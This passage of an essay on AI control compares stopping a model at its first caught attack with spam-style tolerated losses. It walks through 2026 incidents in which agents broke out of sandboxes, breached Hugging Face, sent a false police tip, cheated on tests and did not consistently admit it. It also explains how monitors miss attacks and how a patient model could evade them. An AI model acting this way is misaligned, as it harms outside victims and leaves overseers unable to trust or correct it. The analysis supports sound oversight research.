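OpenAI did something similar with the long-running model mentioned in the first section. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and that training for better memory produced a model that stayed within its limits for longer. OpenAI also turned the failures it had seen into tests. Models that improved on those tests later behaved more safely in real use, which suggests that the training had done more than teach them to pass the tests.

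Anthropic's bumpers plan is less demanding than a permanent shutdown, so a developer is more likely to follow it. But while AI control is designed for the worst case, the bumpers plan is a bet that ordinary training can produce a well-aligned model after a fairly small number of attempts, and that the tests will show when it has.

The main objection is that if the developer penalizes whatever an audit detected, the model may lose the bad tendency or may only stop showing it, and the next audit could look the same either way. Anthropic, which raises this problem itself, thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the tests it has in mind might be able to audit and correct a model thousands of times without making the tests unreliable. But with only two or three tests and some bad luck, a few rounds could produce a dangerous model that passes.

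Repeated failures are a reason to distrust a model that eventually passes. Suppose the tests pass every aligned model and miss 1% of misaligned ones. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, about 1% of the models that pass are misaligned. If only one attempt in 100 does, about half of the models that pass are misaligned. The developer doesn't know which situation it is in, but a long run of failures makes the second more likely, so it should trust a model that passes on the fiftieth attempt much less than one that passes on the first.

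The calculation assumes that the tests stay as good as they were. If the corrections teach models to evade the tests, so that the tests miss 10% of misaligned models, the share of misaligned models among those that pass rises from 1% to 9% in the first situation. A developer can guard against this by reserving some tests and never using their results to choose a correction.

Anthropic also wants researchers to train a misaligned model on purpose and try to get it past every test. If they succeed, the developer knows the tests need work, but the developer learns less if they fail, because the researchers will have tried only some of the many ways a model can be misaligned. Anthropic expects the plan to become less reliable once models are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety.

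### What OpenAI did in 2026

Redwood Research's case for AI control depends on what a developer would do with clear evidence of scheming. OpenAI had weaker evidence in 2026, when it traced the July breach mainly to agents cheating on tests and persisting with tasks that looked impossible. Its responses are still the best available record of what a developer does after noticing that its models have broken their limits. The July 19 row and most of the earlier dates come from OpenAI's own account, and the June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

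| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw disallowed activity by an agent | No stop, and the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how much it mattered |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert | Staff on duty decided that the evaluation could continue |
| July 5 | An outage led to a security incident | The security team made repairs, and evaluations resumed |
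| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity | A full investigation, an end to the evaluation runs, one model's weights quarantined and some training paused for two weeks |
| September 20 | An alert came within 15 minutes | The automatic stop failed, and somebody ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later |

About seven weeks passed between the first observation and the full response. The Hugging Face breach happened during that time, within about a week of the July 5 repairs. OpenAI accepts that some early signs should have led to an earlier response. Each was a chance to prevent the later harm, but the people who saw them either didn't recognize what they meant or didn't think they justified a stop.

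In another possible case of a quiet response, Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had been active on a German wiki. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses looked at the site. Researchers took this as evidence that OpenAI employees had noticed the agents and shut them down, apparently without telling the public. If so, other developers had no chance to learn from the incident. Anthropic's bumpers plan asks developers to share lessons from such incidents so that others can use them.

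OpenAI recognized the problem on July 19, linked the Hugging Face breach to its agents on July 20, and disclosed its involvement on July 21. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while the quarantine applied to the research model behind most of the breach. Agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had played a smaller part. For models at that level, OpenAI's account describes closer monitoring of training and testing rather than a quarantine.

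OpenAI also looked for causes. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. The company responded by rewarding models for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This comes closer to addressing a cause than penalizing break-ins would, because it gives a stuck agent something acceptable to do.

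#### Two and a half hours in September

The September incident tested the new rules. According to Infobae's account of OpenAI's report, the agent first contacted an outside service at 9:50. The monitoring system raised its highest alert 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. The run ended at 12:34.

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, somebody should have paused the run shortly after 10:30, but it continued for another two hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which led to confusion about whether anybody should stop it. When an automatic stop exists, people may assume that a job is supposed to be running because it hasn't stopped.

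The agent did little damage, since it only sent about 20 questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI still responded more broadly than it had to the early signs in May and June. It stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI could restart only after confirming the gap was closed and doing more adversarial testing of the system.

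Both conditions concern the barriers around the model, not its conduct. OpenAI separately decided not to resume the model's training, even though the existing rewards had correctly penalized what it did. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the company planned a new training run with further alignment measures. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, said in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* that the big question was whether OpenAI would "slap a Band-Aid on this" or find the root cause.

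Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its strongest models on October 1, 11 days after the incident. OpenAI now trains these models on stored copies of web pages, without live internet access. Von Arx's question remains open, but the restriction makes it less urgent because a model with the same tendency would have less opportunity to act on it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI didn't say what those safeguards would be.

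Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that such a step would be worth the burden for a company acting alone. InfoCom reports that he argued cutting AI data centers off from the internet would practically mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. OpenAI's stored copy of the web avoids part of this burden. OpenAI also wasn't acting alone, since Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models two weeks before OpenAI announced the change.

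OpenAI gave up two models and had announced no plan to bring them back, but it kept developing new ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), it said in a statement that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. In effect, OpenAI stops each model it catches but tolerates some losses across the series. If the next model comes from much the same training, it may have the same tendencies under a different name. The developer would then have given the attacker the kind of cheap new identity that a spammer has to buy.

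Both abandoned models were also internal research models. OpenAI lost time and computing power by giving them up, but no customers depended on them. The two shutdowns are therefore weak evidence of how a developer would handle the customer pressure that Redwood Research expects.

#### Stopping within 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI introduced a central system for halting research jobs, called Control Room. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job has an identification number, which the software running the model checks with Control Room before producing output. When a person or a monitor orders a stop, the job is cut off from the model's output within 35 seconds. The mechanism doesn't depend on the job's own code, which thousands of researchers may be changing. If Control Room itself breaks down, the model produces nothing, which is the opposite of what Gmail did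 when its spam checks failed.

The 35-second halt begins only when a person or system orders it. In September, 164 minutes passed between the agent's first outside contact and the end of the run. With the same 12-minute wait for an alert, the full 30 minutes for a decision and 35 seconds for the halt, that time would be about 43 minutes. If the highest alerts triggered the halt directly, it would be under 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent on detection.

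Direct halts would also interrupt harmless work whenever the monitor raised a false alarm. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI hasn't published how often it uses the system or how many false alarms have led to a halt. Those figures would show whether false alarms are rare enough to leave people out of the first decision. OpenAI says it aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases.

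### Anthropic and the false police tip

When OpenAI announced its first pause in August, Anthropic suggested that it didn't need one, arguing that its guardrails prevented the kinds of behavior that might require it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently misled nobody. Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites, and called their impact minimal. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

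Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, whichever model was involved. In September, by contrast, OpenAI stopped nearly everything that its strongest models were doing with tools. Anthropic's choice interrupts less work and fits a problem that might affect several models. It would be too narrow for a model that was deliberately working against the company, because the model could make its attempts in other work.

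OpenAI had a similar delay. Mediafax reports that one of its agents gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health portal on June 18. OpenAI discovered this on August 11, during a review of past activity, and told the Australian government on September 10. It failed to detect the access for 54 days, then waited another 30 before telling the government. A stop rule should also specify whom the developer must tell and how soon, since the people affected may need to take their own precautions.

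A two-month delay matters little for a single false tip, but it would make a stop rule useless against a model that could do irreversible harm in an afternoon. By the definition used so far, finding an action that late doesn't count as catching it, although it can still help prevent the next one.

### When a catch may not lead to a stop

The formula for the chance of harm, h/(h + c), assumes that the first catch ends everything. Suppose instead that a catch leads to a lasting stop only with probability q. Each attempt then does its harm with probability h and ends the model's access with probability c × q. Otherwise the model is free to try again. By the same reasoning as before, the chance that the harm happens before a lasting stop is

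P = h / (h + cq).

With h = 0.001 and c = 0.999, the risk is 0.1% if every catch leads to a stop (q = 1), about 1% at q = 0.1, and about 9% at q = 0.01. The detector is equally good in all three cases. The developer catches the model about ten times on average before the process ends at q = 0.1, and about 90 times at q = 0.01. Each further attempt adds at most another 0.1% of risk.

A developer with q = 0.1 could bring the risk back down to 0.1% either by cutting the number of attacks its detector misses to a tenth or by making sure that people follow the stop rule. The second may well be easier, since it depends more on clear authority and regular practice than on new research.

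OpenAI's record before September gives a rough sense of how low q can be. Staff noticed something wrong on four occasions from late May to July 19, and only the last led to a lasting stop. Taken at face value, that makes q one in four, which would give a risk of 0.4% with these rates. Four connected events at one company are far too few to estimate q, and OpenAI has changed its rules since. But they show that an alert can reach the right company and still not lead to a stop.

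#### What learning changes

The formula treats a temporary stop as no stop at all, which is too pessimistic if the developer uses the time to improve its defenses. Suppose each catch allows the developer to multiply the harm rate by r, where r is below 1. If nearly every attempt ends in a catch, the total risk is approximately

P ≈ h / (1 − r(1 − q)).

| Chance that a catch leads to a lasting stop | Risk if the developer learns nothing | Risk if each catch cuts h by a tenth | Risk if each catch halves h |
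|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 0 | Harm is certain eventually | 1% | 0.2% |

If each catch halves the harm rate, the total risk never exceeds about 0.2%, even if the developer never stops the model. This is the best case for treating an AI model the way a mail provider treats spam. It requires every catch to improve the defense against whatever the model tries next, including methods nobody has seen. A defender can't halve the harm rate indefinitely if its detector can't catch some methods at all.

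Corrections could also make things worse, as the objection to the bumpers plan suggests. If each correction raises the harm rate by a tenth because the model gets better at hiding, the risk at q = 0.1 rises from 1% to more than 3%. If the developer never stops the model, harm is again certain eventually, and it comes sooner than it would without the corrections.

OpenAI's detection improved between its two incidents. In July, the alert that led to a full investigation came about a week after the Hugging Face breach began, compared with less than 15 minutes in September. The table's last two columns assume this kind of progress. But Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the steps taken after July had been insufficient, and the stop in September still came two and a half hours after the alert.

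## Estimating how many attacks were missed

The calculations so far have assumed that the catch rate is known, but a defender can't calculate it from its own records, which list only the attacks it caught. If a monitor caught 99 attacks last month, its catch rate was 99% if it missed one and 50% if it missed 99.

### Complaints and test accounts

User reports show a mail provider some of the spam it missed, but not what share of the total. *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* (2006) says only that recipients may notice spam in their inboxes and may report it. The earlier figure of 140,000 reports a day assumed that recipients report one in 100 missed messages, which means 14 million misses a day. If they report one in ten, the same number of reports means 1.4 million.

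Researchers who test spam filters therefore don't take a lack of complaints as proof that a message was sorted correctly. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006), which reports a test of 53 filters on four collections of email totaling 318,482 messages, warns against this assumption and adds that leaving out hard cases also biases the results. Both errors can make filters look better than they are. According to Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007), the next round also allowed for users who are slow to give feedback. In one test, a filter received the correct label for a message only after it had sorted about 1,000 more.

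Testers can measure missed spam without relying on complaints by having known spam sent to their own mailboxes and counting how much reaches the inbox. Kanich and colleagues did this with spam from the Storm botnet, and about one in 15,000 of the pharmacy advertisements reached their Gmail inboxes. They also set up control mailboxes that accepted everything, to check that Storm had sent spam even when none reached an inbox.

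Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam* tests compare commercial filters using three live feeds of spam from around the world. Virus Bulletin (2026) credited one product in March with catching 99.979% of spam, or all but about one message in 4,800. But Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review* (2010) cautions that a product that catches 98% of spam in the test won't necessarily catch 98% of a customer's spam. The published scores may also be better than average, because vendors with weak products have more reason to keep their results private. Răileanu and Luca's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026) reports that half of the products in the second-quarter test took part privately and their results weren't published.

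Neither complaints nor test accounts reveal a fraud that nobody notices. Suppose a scammer emails small companies a $90 bill for a listing in a trade directory that doesn't exist. A bookkeeper who believes the bill and pays it won't report it as spam, and testers can't use the message as known spam until somebody recognizes it as fraud. The most convincing scams probably produce the fewest complaints, so a fall in complaints could mean that fewer scams are getting through or that the ones getting through are more convincing.

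Some missed attacks are discovered later. When Microsoft (2026) compared its own email security product with competitors, it counted a threat as missed by certain rival filters if they hadn't detected it before delivery. Microsoft's product also removes threats from mailboxes after delivery. But a count like this can include only threats that a person or system eventually recognized.

A lack of reports is better evidence that a problem is rare when more people would have reported it. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglary in a city. If 99% of residents respond truthfully and none reports a burglary, burglary is at least rare there. If only 10% respond and none reports one, there could still be many burglaries.

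### An empty log

Suppose a company has run an AI model for a month and its monitor has caught nothing. The model may have made no attempts, the monitor may have missed every attempt, or the model may be waiting for a better moment. The log is empty in all three cases, and the company has no equivalent of a control mailbox to show whether there was anything to catch.

Complaints help less in AI control than in spam defense, because if a model hides a flaw in a program or copies confidential files, there may be no victim who knows that anything happened. Some harm eventually becomes visible, but Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* notes that in the incidents disclosed by August 2026, nobody detected what the models had done for at least several days, and sometimes months.

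The developer could ask the model about missed attacks, but its answers may not be reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked models about their cheating after finding that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, for example by attacking a system outside the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models did not consistently admit to these attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI acknowledges that some models may have misunderstood the rules. A model working against its operators would have more reason to deny what it had done, so its denial would be even less reliable.

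### The rule of three

A log with no caught attempts is still some evidence that they are rare. If each of n actions independently has probability p of producing a caught attempt, the chance of catching nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A developer that has caught nothing in n actions can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

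The limit can be too loose to be useful. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so by the rule the risk is below 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, so the new one could still be many times as dangerous.

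For the AI developer, the rule gives an upper limit only on the rate of *caught* attempts. Dividing that limit by the catch rate, c, gives the upper limit on the rate of all attempts, 3/(n × c). With no catches in n = 10,000 actions, the limits are as follows.

| Catch rate | Most attempts per 10,000 actions | How many of those the monitor would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 6 | 3 |
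| 10% | 30 | 27 |
| 1% | 300 | 297 |

Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

A low limit on the attack rate can still allow many attacks once a developer uses the model widely. If a company's agents take a million actions a day, a limit of six attempts per 10,000 actions allows up to 600 attempts a day, and a monitor with a 50% catch rate would miss up to 300 of them. To lower the limit to one missed attempt a day, the company would need three million actions without a catch.

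### Starting from a suspicion

The rule of three leaves out the developer's prior beliefs. To include them, the developer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Suppose the developer starts with a 20% suspicion that the model makes attempts at all. The monitor catches half of all attempts, and it has caught nothing in 10,000 actions. If the model made an attempt once in 1,000 actions on average, each action would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing a catch. The chance of an empty log would be (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If the model made no attempts, and leaving false alarms aside, the log would certainly be empty. The updated suspicion is therefore

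(0.20 × 0.007) / (0.20 × 0.007 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 0.002,

or about 0.2%. The result is very different if the model would make attempts less often.

| How often the model would make an attempt | Catches expected in 10,000 actions | Suspicion after an empty log |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 actions | 5 | 0.2% |
| Once in 10,000 actions | 0.5 | 13% |
| Once in 100,000 actions | 0.05 | 19% |
| Once in a million actions | 0.005 | 19.9% |

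The developer probably doesn't know how often the model would attempt an attack. If the developer splits its 20% suspicion equally between a rate of once in 1,000 actions and a rate of once in a million, the empty log reduces the total to about 11%, nearly all of it for the lower rate.

If the monitor caught nothing in ten million actions, the last row would also fall to about 0.2%. The company could collect that many actions in ten days. But a model that did make attempts would make about ten in that time if nobody stopped it, and the first would have a 50% chance of getting past the monitor. The developer can get this evidence only by taking the risk it is trying to measure, so it should collect as much as possible while the model has too little access to do irreversible harm.

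When no events have been observed, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Winkler and colleagues tried several assumptions that each represented little prior information about the contrast agent, and the resulting 95% limits on its risk ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. Similarly, two developers who start with suspicions of 20% and 2% will still disagree about how likely rare attempts are after reading the same log with no recorded attempts.

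Choosing pessimistic numbers doesn't always make a decision safer. The newborn daughter of one of the three researchers was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 13,000 for the test's false-positive rate. Using that limit, the chance that she had the rare disorder was under 2%, compared with about 5% using the researchers' best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000. An AI developer that assumes the highest false-alarm rate consistent with its records would likewise be too quick to dismiss the first alarm after a long silence.

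### Attackers who pick their moment

These calculations treat every action as an equally good chance to attack. A model that waits for a good opportunity would let nearly all of them pass. If only three of the 10,000 actions gave it access to anything worth attacking, then n is 3. The rule of three is inaccurate for such a small n, but an exact calculation puts the 95% upper limit on caught attempts at 63% of opportunities. Dividing by a 50% catch rate gives more than 100%, so the data can't rule out that the model attacked at every opportunity.

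Bayes' rule gives a similar answer. If the model would have attempted an attack at each of the three opportunities, the monitor had a one in eight chance of missing all three, so the empty log reduces a 20% suspicion to about 3%. But if the model is waiting for something that hasn't happened yet, such as broader access or a day when the monitor is down, the log would be empty whether or not the suspicion is correct, and the suspicion stays at 20% however many ordinary actions the developer observes.

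The developer should therefore count the good opportunities to attack that a model has passed up, which may be far fewer than its actions. The developer also shouldn't expect a clean record to continue after giving the model more access.

A developer can create more opportunities by planting fake ones, called honeypots, and watching whether the model takes them. Experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), disagree about whether the results mean much. A lot depends on whether the model can tell the fakes from real opportunities. If it can't, and the developer would notice every attempt, a model that passes up 300 fakes probably takes fewer than 1% of real opportunities of the same kind. A model that recognizes the fakes may pass them up for that reason, so the test doesn't show how often it would take real ones.

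### Planting attacks to test the monitor

To get the catch rate to divide by, the developer can plant attacks. Staff, or a model told to misbehave, carry out known attacks among ordinary actions, and the developer counts how many it catches. This is like sending known spam to a test account. If the developer catches 95 of 100 planted attacks, the best estimate of the catch rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 89% to 98%. Alarm reviewers must not know which alarms are tests, because the catch rate also depends on the reviewers.

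The rule of three also applies to misses. If the developer catches all n planted attacks, its miss rate is probably below 3/n. It would need to catch all of 300 planted attacks to show a catch rate of at least 99%, and all of 3,000 to show at least 99.9%.

Planted attacks may not resemble real ones. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes AISI tests in which the same monitor missed less than 1% of one set of attacks and about 23% of another. If every miss did harm, even a perfect stop rule would leave about a 23% chance of harm from an attack like those in the second set. An untrusted model might use its best method, so the developer should plan around its monitor's worst test result. Real attempts could still be harder to catch than any of the planted attacks.

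AISI faced a version of this problem when it checked its cheating monitor against examples that people had found by hand. If a monitor catches 80% of such examples and flags 40 cases in new data, assuming the same catch rate gives an estimate of 50 cases in total. The true number could be higher, because cheating that people can find may also be easier for a monitor to find. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

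Spam researchers have also had to worry about realism. The public collection that Cormack describes combined real email from the energy company Enron with spam from elsewhere, for privacy reasons. The researchers altered the spam to look as if it had been sent to the same people. A filter could have scored well by spotting the alterations, but the results suggested that none did. They could also compare those results with tests on three people's real mail, which gave the same general impression. An AI developer may have no real attempts to compare with its planted ones.

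Many misses may also share one cause. If 1,000 planted attacks are variations on ten ideas, and the monitor either recognizes an idea or doesn't, the developer has effectively run about ten tests. Catching all 1,000 then puts an upper bound of about 26% on the miss rate, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent tests would give. A second monitor won't help if it misses the same ideas.

A shared cause also limits what a developer can infer from an empty log. In the Bayesian example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the monitor can't recognize the model's method at all. For a model that would make an attempt once in 1,000 actions, the empty log then reduces the developer's suspicion to 2.6% instead of 0.2%. More actions without a catch will never reduce it below about 2.4%, because a monitor that can't recognize the method would miss every attempt. Reducing it further requires a different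 kind of check.

### Catch rates go out of date

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the AISI researchers had anticipated. A catch rate that a developer measured on one model may therefore overstate the catch rate on the next. Suppose the miss rate is 0.5% today and doubles with each new model. If every miss does harm and no attempts follow the first catch, a developer with a 1% cap on the chance of harm will reach the cap with the next model and 2% with the one after.

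An outdated catch rate can also hide a growing problem. If a monitor catches 40 attempts in one month and 20 in the next, the model may be making half as many attempts, or the monitor may be catching half as large a share. The developer can tell which by planting attacks every month, but it needs many to detect a small change. With 300 planted attacks, it should expect three misses at a catch rate of 99% and six at 98%, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 3,000, it should expect 30 and 60, a difference that chance is unlikely to produce.

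The planted attacks have to change as well. Developers fix the weaknesses that old tests expose, so a monitor can keep scoring high on those tests while getting worse at catching new attacks. Spam testers can collect the new material that spammers keep inventing from live feeds, but an AI developer has to invent most of its test attacks itself. The developer should also repeat the measurement before giving each new model more access.

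## Choosing a defense for each use of advanced AI

A company can use both kinds of defense on the same AI model, because some of the model's possible failures would do far more harm than others. Five questions help match a defense to each kind of failure.

| Question | Answer that favors tolerating some losses | Answer that favors stopping at the first catch |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Yes | No |
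| Does one catch tell us about other copies? | No, the attackers are separate | Yes, the copies share weights |
| Will people honor the stop? | No, so all they can do is improve the defense | Yes, and they have practiced it |
| Can the defender count its misses? | Yes, from complaints or rechecks | No, or only roughly |
| Does the attacker improve between attempts? | More slowly than the defense | Faster than the defense |

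The first question matters most because no answer to the others can make harm tolerable if nobody can undo it. In that case, the other answers show only whether stopping the first time the model is caught would work. If people wouldn't actually stop, or detection would come too late, the developer has to limit what the model can reach from the start.

Counting misses matters more in a tolerated-loss defense, because without a count, the defender doesn't know how much loss they are accepting. In a stop-on-catch defense, the defender needs only good reason to believe that a catch is much more likely than harm.

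The fifth question is whether attackers can share what they learn. Spammers improve, but so do filters, and spammers mostly work separately. Copies of an AI model may be able to pool what they learn. In the July breach, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents shared more than 70,000 notes and messages, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. One agent's discovery could therefore help hundreds of others. Stopping all the copies ends this shared learning as well as the attempts.

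### Cheating on assigned tasks

An AI agent might cheat on a programming task by changing a test so that faulty code passes. A developer has reason to tolerate some of this cheating, because somebody can usually repair the code and the developer can estimate how many cheats it missed by rechecking a sample of finished work.

The AI security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026 that includes how often AI agents cheat. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the results across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 had a rate of 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%.

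All of these models are still on sale. We do learn about every copy of a model when we catch one cheating, but if developers had to withdraw a model after its first cheat, they would have to withdraw all of these models, including the best. Developers and their customers are in effect using a tolerated-loss defense.

Gray Swan would tolerate much less cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes it as saying the target rate should be "very close to 0%", because agents get many such chances to cheat each day. An agent with 100 chances a day would cheat about four times every five days at Astra's rate and 63 times a day at Gemini 3.8 Flash's. These cheats add up, but as long as each one is small and repairable, the developer can weigh the total harm against the effort of preventing it, as a mail provider does with spam.

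The harm from each cheat may not stay small. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow even if the cheating rate stays constant, because more capable models could find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect. A developer therefore has to ask the first question again for each new model.

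Publishing how often each model cheats helps correct cheating, because customers can move to a model that cheats less, much as search users once left AltaVista for Google. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety.

### Misuse by customers

Customers who misuse a model resemble spammers. Most have no connection with one another, so catching one reveals little about the rest. Developers ban that customer's account rather than shut down the model, which would cut off everyone else who uses it.

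Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous half-year. The figures cover all violations of its policies, including use from countries it doesn't serve, so the nearly eightfold rise could reflect more misuse, more customers or stricter enforcement.

The same page gives a rough idea of how many bans were false alarms. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about 0.4% of the total. But many people banned by mistake probably never appealed. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million would be mistakes. That estimate is probably too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

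A ban often doesn't stop a determined customer. Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of using Claude's answers to improve Alibaba's own models. LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks* reports that they ran more than 151 million exchanges from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts between May and July 2026, or roughly 43,000 per account. They therefore got a lot of use out of each account before they lost it.

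Other operations achieve very little. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that produced social media posts about American technology policy. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement. OpenAI banned both groups. The operators expected to lose accounts, and one of their work reports on Facebook recommended creating backups.

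Developers try to learn from each case, as mail providers do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company used lessons from the cases it describes to strengthen its safeguards and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Outsiders can also reveal what a developer missed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian scam ring that OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp.

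Attackers are improving too. LBC describes a hacking group that used AI to build a system that detected when security software flagged the group's malware, then rewrote the code until it got through. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, the share belonging to medium- and high-risk users rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second. Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to analyze, so the trend may not hold for all banned accounts.

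A loss that the developer can tolerate may still be permanent for the victim. According to The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*, two linked Iranian units with 16 Claude accounts claimed to have surveilled or profiled 6,388 Iranians over a year. Banning the accounts can't erase what the units learned. The number of missed accounts is a poor measure of the harm, and a developer should spend much more on finding a few accounts like these than on finding thousands that send junk.

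### Unauthorized actions on outside systems

When an agent breaks into another organization's computers, people can usually repair the damage, but the victims never agreed to bear the risk. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the July breach as the most severe such case the company has found among its own models. Citing Fortune, Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports more than 100 incidents in which leading developers' agents left their restricted environments and attacked outside organizations.

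In this case, the developer can learn a lot about the other copies of the model from catching one, and victims may not notice the harm for weeks. Both are reasons to stop the model after one catch. But the harm is usually repairable, so the stop can be temporary and limited to some of the model's uses. The developer can halt every copy with similar access, find the cause, fix it and restart.

Developers also need a reason to consider other people's losses. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a 2026 essay, argues that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. If OpenAI had to pay for each breach, it would have a financial reason to stop sooner.

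### Attempts at irreversible harm

Nobody proposes tolerating a steady rate of irreversible catastrophes, but people disagree about how likely these catastrophes are and whether developers will see enough smaller failures to learn from first.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for relying on such learning in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that organizations give a system important decisions only after it has worked reliably in less critical settings, so bad behavior shows up while it does little harm. They also think estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models to calculate from. If they are right, a numerical cap on that chance is mostly guesswork.

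They recommend resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, defenses against specific risks, mandatory reporting of incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Many of these measures would help even if catastrophic AI turned out to be a real danger.

The incidents of 2026 support this view in one important way. According to the later essay, the agents' behavior became public while they were "still far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces". People reacted strongly even though the harm was fairly small. A tolerated-loss defense works best when failures are early and visible, as these were.

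But the essay also concedes that its framework assumed too confidently that companies would take basic precautions, and gave too little weight to risks during development and testing. This weakens the argument about gradual adoption, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before customers could decide whether to trust them.

The 2025 argument also relies on developers stopping a system when it misbehaves. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that breaks traffic laws or tries to steal after being told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. They say this would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign". But OpenAI's staff noticed three signs of trouble before July 19 without a lasting shutdown, so a developer can't assume that warning signs will lead to one.

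Some measures that promote resilience would make it harder to stop an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor favor releasing open models, though cautiously, because this spreads defensive tools and prevents a few companies from controlling AI. They acknowledge that open releases might also make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't stop every copy.

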